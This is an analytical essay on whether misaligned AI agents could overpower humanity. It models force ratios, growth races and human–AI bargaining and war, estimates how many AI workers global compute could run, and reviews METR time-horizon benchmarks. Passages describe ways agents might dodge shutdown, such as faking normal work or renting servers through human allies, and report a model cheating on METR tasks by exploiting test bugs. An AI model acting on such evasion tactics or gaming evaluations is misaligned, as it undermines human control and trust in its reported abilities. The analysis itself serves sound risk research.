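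If 1,000 soldiers fight 10,000 of equal quality, the larger army wipes out the smaller one and loses only about 50 soldiers. For a draw, each of the 1,000 would have to be a hundred times as effective as each enemy soldier. By the same reasoning, to draw against China's whole army at once, each of Britain's 7,000 troops would have had to be about 13,000 times as effective as a Chinese soldier. The British never faced the whole army at once, and the law is a poor guide to wars in which most of one side's soldiers are away from the fighting.

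An army is much weaker when it fights in separate groups. If the army of 10,000 arrives in ten groups of 1,000, one after another, the smaller army needs only ten times the quality instead of a hundred times. In a conflict between governments and AI agents, either side would make things much easier for the other if its members acted separately and at different times. The law also assumes that neither side gets reinforcements, but AI agents could quickly replace lost copies as long as they had computers to run them on.

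### Racing to outgrow everyone else

AI agents might not have to fight from a weak position if they could wait and grow. Suppose an actor controls 1 percent of the world's resources and doubles them every year, while everyone else's grow by 3 percent a year. It equals the rest of the world after t years, where

0.01 × 2^t = 0.99 × 1.03^t

so t = ln(99) / ln(2 / 1.03), or about 7 years. An actor that started with one ten-thousandth of the world's resources would need about 14 years, so a start a hundred times smaller only doubles the wait. The gap between the growth rates matters far more. If everyone else's resources grew by 50 percent a year, perhaps because they were using the same AI technology, an actor that started with 1 percent would need 16 years. If everyone else's doubled every year too, it would never catch up.

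Bostrom calls the end of such a race a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. The time needed to reach it depends on how much power is enough. If a tenth of everyone else's power were enough, the actor in the first example would reach that level in about three and a half years, half the time it needs to match everyone else.

Like the earlier example of AI agents' growing wealth, this calculation assumes that nobody stops the growth. After seven years of doubling, the actor would own more than the whole world owns today, and other people would have had years to try to stop it with taxes, lawsuits or bombs.

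### More power than the rest of the world combined

According to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano claim that an actor needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. If this is true, the actor has to start out about as powerful as a major state or grow much faster than everyone else for some time. Kokotajlo disagrees and cites the Spanish conquests in the Americas as counterexamples.

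On the simplest contest success function, misaligned agents need more power than the rest of the world to have a better than even chance of winning, but they could still win with less. At a power ratio of 0.1 with m equal to 1, a single attempt succeeds about 9 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 61 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, since people would learn from each failure and the agents that failed might not get another try. Still, a society that has to win every contest is in a worse position than its advantage in any one of them suggests.

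The claim also assumes that the rest of the world combines. Suppose ten equally powerful states resist an AI system that is as powerful as any one of them. The system could face all ten at once, or it could face them one at a time and add the power of each state it defeats to its own. The contest success function gives these chances that it defeats all ten:

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
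| All ten states at once | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| One state after another | 2% | 9% | 30% |

When luck matters most, the AI system is more likely to win a single contest than a long series, because a series gives it more chances to be unlucky. It is about thirty times as likely to win against a divided world as against a united one when power matters most. Both rows are simplifications, since a conqueror rarely gets full use of what it conquers and the remaining states would have strong reasons to unite after the first defeat.

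Grace and Christiano's claim, as Kokotajlo reports it, is a reasonable rule for an open contest against people who see it coming and resist together, but it is too strong as a requirement for every takeover. Someone who rejects the claim still has to explain why people would be divided, surprised or unlucky, because the weaker side usually loses at a power ratio of 0.1.

### Whether there would be a fight

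All of this assumes that the two sides fight, but most conflicts of interest don't end in war. Many political scientists explain this with James Fearon's theory from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so instead of fighting, both sides would do better to divide what is in dispute according to each side's chance of winning. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* notes that such a settlement exists whatever the odds, as long as war does some damage, however little.

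*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If p is the AI side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of all resources that the war would destroy, the AI side can expect p(1 − d) from a war and humans can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With an even chance of winning and a fifth of everything destroyed, each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful deal that gave the AI side between 40 and 60 percent. The range of acceptable deals is always as wide as the fraction that war would destroy.

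An AI agent, like any actor in Goldstein's model, prefers war to the status quo whenever its expected gain from war is larger than its current share. A weak agent with a 9 percent chance of winning can expect about 7 percent of the total after the same losses. If its current share is zero, it prefers war even at these odds. A low chance of winning deters an agent only if it has something to lose, such as an income, permission to keep running or the chance of a better opportunity later.

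Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks AI agents would usually do better to compromise. His exchange with Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper, according to *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's introduction to it on an online forum. In Barnett's view, takeover is attractive only to an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AI systems. Any weaker agent would be taking a large risk to get things it could probably get more easily by trading under a system of laws. He also thinks AI agents would want to protect property rights, because newer AI systems might one day rob them in turn. Much like Bales, he argues that humans too weak to resist are also too weak to be worth attacking.

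If AI agents already owned 99 percent of the world's wealth, robbing humans would gain them at most the other 1 percent. Today humans own almost all of it, so AI agents would have the most to gain now, but they are also at their weakest. The danger would come in between, if AI agents became strong enough to take what humans own before earning much wealth themselves.

In the basic model of *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2024), humanity and one moderately powerful AI system each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had kept the peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that peaceful trade would be worth more than a successful attack. To use invented numbers, if an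 attack gains the AI system 10 units and trade gains it 2 units a year, it does better to keep the peace as long as it expects more than five years of trade. The proposal works only while humans have something AI systems want to buy.

### Why a deal might fail

Fearon's theory also explains why wars happen anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes his two main reasons: each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it, and the sides cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. The essay is about states, and argues that there is a significant risk that some of them would go to war to stop a rival from developing superintelligence first. Humans would then be fighting one another when they most needed to act together.

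A disagreement about who would win can rule out every deal. Suppose the AI agents think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, humans think the AI agents have a 30 percent chance, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. The AI agents will accept no less than 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of the total. Humans expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent from fighting, so they will give up no more than 44 percent. Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war that could serve as evidence, and biological weapons that kill people would not harm software. People may also refuse to believe that AI systems can be opponents at all, and someone who thinks humans can switch the AI off at no cost will offer it nothing.

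Misaligned AI agents that have been hiding their goals would also find it hard to negotiate, because asking for a deal would reveal that they want something different from what people intended. People might then retrain them or shut them down. A human rebel can at least negotiate from a hiding place that the government doesn't own.

Trust is a bigger problem when power is shifting. Suppose the same amount of resources is available to divide this year and next year. The AI agents would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance next year. A war destroys a fifth of the resources, and the winner keeps what is left for both years. Humans who fight now can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 years' worth of resources. If they keep the peace, the AI agents can offer them as little as 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 next year, because that is all humans could then expect from fighting.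 Even if the AI agents gave up everything this year, humans would end up with only 1.08, so they do better by fighting now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 1.3 and the AI agents 0.7 to a war this year, from which the AI agents can expect only 0.48. But the AI agents would have to hand over at least 0.3 next year, when they could get away with handing over 0.08, and humans have no way to make them keep the deal. The main reply to Barnett is that compromise may be better for both sides at every moment and still fail, because the side that is weaker now expects to change the terms later. AI agents might also foresee a human attack and strike first.

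The speed of the shift makes a large difference. If the AI agents' chance rose only from 30 to 40 percent, humans could count on at least 0.48 next year, and there would be plenty of room for a deal. Goldstein notes that Fearon reached a similar conclusion in later work, finding that rational actors can often still bargain when power shifts gradually and that sudden shifts are the most dangerous. Humans and AI agents would most want to negotiate about whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans may switch them off, but a compromise on either would directly shift power and so change who could enforce it.

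*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AI systems could make credible commitments that humans cannot, and use them when bargaining with one another. Two AI systems might, for example, inspect each other's code to check that a promise will be kept. Humans would find such a promise much harder to check, so this could help AI agents unite against humans more than it helps humans make peace with them.

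If a war did start, the two sides might also struggle to limit it. Goldstein gives a simple game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that fights a total war against a limited one gets 0.3, and its opponent gets nothing. A side does better by holding back only if the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have limited wars by relying on obvious stopping points, such as coastlines, cities and the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare, so the two sides could not exchange the usual kinds of restraint. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems some physical territory, and also suggests capping increases in their capabilities and letting them take part in democratic politics.

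Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power because the costs of war shrink as the gap in power grows, which gives the stronger side less reason to bargain. In the model, if the AI agents had a 99.9 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.1 percent of all resources, they would still prefer some deals to fighting. But those deals would leave humans with between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of all resources, and humans would have no way to enforce them.

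## How many AI workers the available computers could run

The number of AI workers that could run at once is a simple division:

Number of workers = available compute / compute per worker

A data centre that performs 10^20 FLOP per second could run 100,000 AI workers if each needed 10^15 FLOP per second, or a million if each needed 10^14. People disagree about which figures to use for the available compute and the compute per worker. The available compute could be the machines that trained one model, everything one company uses, or every AI chip in the world. For the compute per worker, some authors use an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. Others count the tokens a model needs to do a person's work, or start from what the work costs.

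The large estimates mostly rely on the fact that training a model takes far more compute than running it. A company may use a huge data centre for months to train a single model, and the same machines can then run an enormous number of copies of it. Training a human expert also takes a long time, but it produces only one expert.

### Karnofsky's 300 million workers

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his own blog, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no more capable than people. He imagines that around 2036 somebody builds the first AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses biology, including the human brain, to estimate how much compute such a system would need. On his assumptions, the system takes 10^30 FLOP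 to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run:

10^30 FLOP / 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is a little over 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year with the same amount of compute that training took. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6 percent of that. They would outnumber the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

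The result depends heavily on the assumed 10^14 FLOP per second per worker, which is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Carlsmith, in separate work, thought 10^15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. At 10^15, Karnofsky's calculation gives only 30 million workers. But he says Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give more than 300 million, because the training run would be larger too. His copies also run 24 hours a day, so 300 million of them would do the work of about 950 million people working eight hours a day.

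Karnofsky then assumes, for the sake of argument, that all these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. Since 6 percent is not a majority, his argument depends on their numbers growing. The AI workers could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same machines, which might take their numbers into the billions. Many would have the skills of scientists, software engineers or financial traders, so he thinks their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

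Without that growth, the power ratio depends mostly on who counts as resisting. If all 300 million AI workers were hostile and as effective as people in the physical world, the ratio would be only 0.06 against everyone of working age. But most of those people would be busy growing food or looking after children, and would not know how to fight an AI system. Against 35 million people who could help, the ratio would be about 9.

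People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems would find a way around this, for instance by persuading human allies to rent other servers, or by faking their normal work while using the company's machines for something else. He also doesn't think that running only a few AI systems would make people safe, because most of the world's computers would then be available to any system that broke into them. A single AI could copy itself onto a few servers, make some money and rent more. So the number of AI workers that could run matters even if few are running.

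### Whether an economy could use so many workers

An economy might take many years to find a use for 300 million new AI workers. They would need data, equipment, customers and somebody to check their work, and companies are slow to reorganise even around technology that clearly works. If millions of the AI workers tried to make money in the same way, such as by trading shares, each would earn less. The growth Karnofsky describes would then stall, because the AI workers couldn't rent more computers until somebody paid them.

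The same problem appears in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projects how much compute AI companies will have in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Even with such extremely fast progress, Dean expects the leading company to spend only about 6 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and 35 percent on their experiments. Running more researchers would leave too little compute for this work. Dean describes the split as a best guess, but a company seems to have little reason to run researchers who would sit idle.

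This is a good objection to the idea that hundreds of millions of AI workers would quickly transform the economy. It is a weaker objection to the idea that they could take over, because agents planning an attack don't need customers. But they do need chips to run on, and a company with useful work for only ten million copies would probably use its other chips for something else. The hostile agents would have to seize those chips, or persuade somebody to hand them over, before they could reach Karnofsky's numbers.

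### Counting tokens

Karnofsky had to guess how much compute a future system would need. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, based its estimate on an existing model, GPT-5. It looked at how many digital workers OpenAI had the hardware to run on the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day, using two methods. The first started from computing capacity. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day in practice. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 used between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each token. Each parameter takes about two operations, so producing a token took 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, and OpenAI could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method started from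 the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that used the model through their own software gives 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave Epoch a median of about 19 trillion.

The harder step is converting tokens into people, and Epoch again did this in two ways:

- People think at around 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that comes to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the thinking of about 80 million workers.
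- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would equal 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Combining these, Epoch got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The second conversion is probably better because it compares finished work. A model may need thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance, but Epoch notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts. METR's tasks all involve software, though, so the second conversion could be badly wrong for persuasion or military planning.

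Epoch also tried the brain-based method. Spread over a day, 10^25 FLOP is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, enough for roughly 100,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each. That is about 70 times smaller than Epoch's own estimate of 7 million workers, although its article gives the difference as about 500 times. The ratio falls to about 20 if the brains run for eight hours a day, as Epoch's workers do, instead of all day, because the same compute would then support about 350,000 brains.

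Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but still a tiny part of the world's workforce. It is also far more than the number of people who build AI, as the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees between them. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might charge $50 to $100. That saving gives companies a strong reason to find uses for more AI workers, which partly addresses the worry that nobody would employ them.

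### Why the estimates differ

Other authors have reached very different totals. In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the machines that trained it. He assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the machines performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At 10^12 FLOP per token, they could produce 3 million tokens a second, enough to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

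Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives only a rough figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the machines used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the size of the data centres companies plan to have by about 2027. To illustrate his worry, he imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

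Dean forecasts about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. The detailed table for the last quarter of that year gives a lower figure of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which would produce about 40 percent as much output. The company could choose to run more copies or faster ones. With a thousand of the specialised chips that Dean expects, it could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Running only 1,000 copies would make each one 30 times as fast but cut total output to about a fifteenth.

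The lowest estimate comes from Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, observed in late 2024 that models were starting to solve harder problems by using much more compute on each one. The first AI systems to match top experts might therefore be extremely expensive to run. He supposed that OpenAI's spending on compute would triple every year for three years, from $5 billion a year to about $15 million an hour. He also supposed that an expert costs $300 an hour, that an AI system of the same ability costs ten times as much, and that it works four hours for every hour a person works:

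$15 million / $300 / 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

The last column of the table makes these estimates comparable by converting each into the equivalent number of people working eight hours a day at human speed, ignoring weekends.

| Estimate | Year made | Method | Result | In eight-hour human workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes | 2022 | Training compute around 2036, divided by 10^14 FLOP per second | 300 million | 950 million |
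| Davidson | 2023 | Machines that trained GPT-4, at ten tokens a second per copy | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | One company's compute budget around 2027, divided by the price of an expert-level AI | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Amodei | 2024, repeated in 2026 | Machines that train a powerful model around 2027 | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | 30 million or more |
| Dean | 2025 | 6 percent of one company's compute at the end of 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed | 150 million |
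| Epoch AI, tokens | 2025 | OpenAI's daily tokens, divided by tokens per working day | 7 million | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, brain | 2025 | OpenAI's compute for running models, divided by 10^15 FLOP per second | 100,000 | 350,000 |

Karnofsky's total is about a thousand times Davidson's, mainly because they are writing about different dates. Karnofsky's training run, spread over a year, needs about 10,000 times as much hardware as GPT-4's did. But each of his workers needs ten times as much compute as one of Davidson's, which reduces the ratio to about a thousand.

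Greenblatt's total is low even though he expects a very large budget, because each worker costs $3,000 an hour. That would rent about 1,500 H100 chips at roughly $2 an hour each, the price that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates for Anthropic in 2024. Milkweed's *Compute as People* calculates that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in about half an hour, for tasks that models can already do. These figures are 3,000 times apart, but both could be right, because work at the very edge of a model's ability may take vastly more attempts and checking than work it can do easily.

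The budget in Greenblatt's calculation has been about right so far. Tripling each year from $5 billion gives $15 billion for 2025 and $45 billion for 2026. Epoch reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The price per worker is much less certain. If expert-level AI cost a tenth as much as a person instead of ten times as much, the same budget would pay for 2 million AI workers.

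Even if Greenblatt is right that there would be few AI workers at first, that would not be very reassuring. He thinks efficiency could improve fiftyfold in a year, which would turn 20,000 workers into a million. When a reader asked how long the workers would stay expensive, he replied that three months or less seemed plausible. By the time a company could afford millions of expert-level workers, it could also afford some well beyond any human expert.

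### The calculation with newer data

Epoch AI has since published better estimates of AI companies' compute in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year to run models. Half of 1.74 million is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the earlier calculation. If each chip still supported as many workers as before, OpenAI could have run about 13 million digital workers.

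The next table applies the same conversion, about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, to other developers and to the world. The world figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and had about 16 million of them running. OpenAI is the only developer whose split between running models and other work is even roughly known, so the third column is an illustration for everyone else.

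| Who uses the compute | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Digital workers if half the compute runs models | If all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 13 million | 25 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 12 million | 23 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 9 million | 17 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4 million | 9 million |
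| Whole world | 16 million | 117 million | 233 million |

The estimate of available compute is now far more reliable than the estimate of workers per chip. OpenAI disclosed how much electrical power its data centres used, and Epoch calculated how many chips that power would run. Epoch's separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills was very close, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Milkweed's figure of half an hour of chip time per hour of work implies six eight-hour workers per chip instead of 15, and Epoch's original interval would allow anything from about one to more than 600.

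If every AI chip in the world had been running GPT-5 at the end of 2025, they would have run 233 million AI workers, a number equal to almost 5 percent of the working-age population. That is close to Karnofsky's 6 percent, but his workers can do any remote job, which GPT-5 could not. His workers also all belong to one company, while the world's chips have many owners. A misaligned model at OpenAI would start with OpenAI's chips and would have to gain control of the others to run that many workers.

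Ownership may matter less as the biggest companies use a larger share. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch points out that if their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20 percent share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch doubts that compute can keep growing so fast after that, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

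The hardware Karnofsky describes could arrive well before 2036. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year if they averaged 40 percent of their top speed. Dean expects the world to have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which would raise the total to about 1.3 × 10^30. Dean's forecast has held up well so far. Its figure for the end of 2025 was 18 million, which is between Epoch's figures for chips sold and chips running. But all the world's chips together would only match a training run that Karnofsky attributes to a single developer.

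A more recent estimate uses memory instead of FLOP. An AI agent must keep the text it is working on in fast memory, so a chip can run out of memory while it still has computing speed to spare. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page summarises an October 2026 report by Jason Li, who estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open models. At human speed, the agents using the best models would do the work of about 100 million to 500 million people on eight-hour days. In the accompanying newsletter, Epoch AI asked whether there would be enough work for the agents, since they could outnumber American workers.

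Each chip also quickly becomes more useful, which a count of chips alone misses. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. A company that tripled its budget every year could therefore afford about 39 times as many workers of the same ability each year. In practice, companies spend much of the saving on better models, so they get fewer workers than this but more capable ones.

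Estimates based on sales are much lower. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post, puts the total at 6.8 million worldwide in early 2026, about half of what the newer data give for OpenAI alone. One of its methods counts only the workers that the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for. It also assumes each worker produces 100 tokens a second throughout the working week, about twelve times Epoch's estimate of human thinking speed. This method gives some indication of how many AI workers customers were already paying for, which can be far below the number the chips could run.

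### What a head count leaves out

An AI worker running at fifty times human speed counts as fifty workers, but it could finish a year of step-by-step reasoning in about a week, which fifty workers at human speed could not do. Speed would matter most in a crisis, when people need days to meet and agree on a response. It would help less with physical tasks. Amodei notes that the very fast AI systems he describes might still have to wait for machines, experiments or other software.

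Unreliability reduces the effective number of AI workers. If an agent completes a task half the time and its failures are easy to detect, each success takes two attempts on average, so the effective workforce is half as large. Undetected mistakes are worse. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of completing 20 steps without an error. Someone secretly planning a takeover would also have few chances to test the plan, and a single visible mistake could expose it.

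Extra workers may also repeat what others have done. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team may only repeat the first team's discovery, which is mostly worthless. Copies of a single model could be especially prone to this, since they are likely to have similar ideas and overlook the same things. But Epoch points out that AI workers could share what they learn with millions of others, so they might need to solve each problem only once.

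AI workers also aren't equally good at everything. A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that an AI system might be 10 percent better than people at deep conceptual work and ten times better at running many quick experiments, so no single number of human equivalents would describe it. Greenblatt agreed that the number would vary by field, but thought a single number could still serve as a minimum if the AI system beat top experts at almost everything.

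Current systems do not meet that condition. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Even a small shortfall can waste a huge workforce. If AI workers did nine tenths of a project instantly and people had to do the last tenth at their usual pace, the project would go only ten times as fast, however many AI workers there were. Hostile agents would also have to get people to do that last tenth without their finding out what it was for.

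## What benchmarks show about AI ability against human ability

Estimating the power of AI workers requires knowing how able each one is as well as how many there are. Ability is the factor A in the product N × A × h × e. Most of the evidence about A comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that give every model a comparable score. A typical benchmark reports the share of tasks a model gets right, which can be compared with human ability only if people take the same test. METR's time horizon is unusual because it expresses an AI system's ability in human working time.

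### How METR builds the time horizon

The measurement starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

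P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, P(t) is the chance that the agent completes it, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which P(t) is 80 percent, which is H divided by 4^(1/k).

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

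*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

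| Model | Released | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

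Since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223 days on the old tasks. Since 2023, it was 131 days on the new tasks (107 to 161) and 165 days on the old ones (129 to 211). Since 2024, it was 89 days, but this figure is based on fewer models and METR gives no interval for it. The highest value on METR's chart is 16 hours or more, for Claude Mythos Preview, but that value is unreliable.

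### Where the measurement breaks down

Long tasks are the most informative for recent models, and METR has few of them. Its enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People have completed only five under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". When a model succeeds at almost every task, there are very few failures to use in fitting the curve, and one badly designed task can move the horizon by hours.

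The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5 did not change between the two estimates in the table, but its estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. GPT-4's fell by 35 percent. Together these revisions made progress look faster.

Reliability is a bigger problem for anyone interested in takeover. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points imply that k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5's horizon would be under four minutes at 95 percent and about half a minute at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates were about 14.5 hours at 50 percent and about one hour at 80 percent, an even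 wider gap. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

Cheating can make even the 50 percent horizon almost meaningless. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its tasks in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test, or using a method the task forbids, as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. At one doubling every 131 days, horizons would take about 20 months to grow that much. Neither way of counting is clearly right for estimating power. A model that cheats has not shown that it could do the task, but it has shown an ability to get around rules, which agents trying to take control would also do.

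METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and the people who set the times had only a new employee's knowledge of the background. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster, so METR thinks it probably overestimates how long experts need. OpenAI has tested agents on its own researchers' tasks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. On METR's curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete a three-hour task 70 to 80 percent of the time, depending on k.

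In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between time horizons estimated with METR's method and those inside AI companies is large and growing. He finds that, at 80 percent success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. This is a serious objection to using the estimates to forecast what agents can do at work. It is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rate would understate the progress.

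METR has been moving away from neatly defined tasks. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to evaluate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring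 philosophical arguments.

### Tests closer to power

Taking control of the world would require skills that most benchmarks don't measure. Three kinds of test come closer to measuring them, but each covers only part of what AI agents would need.

One benchmark is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Companies have released stronger models since that test in April.

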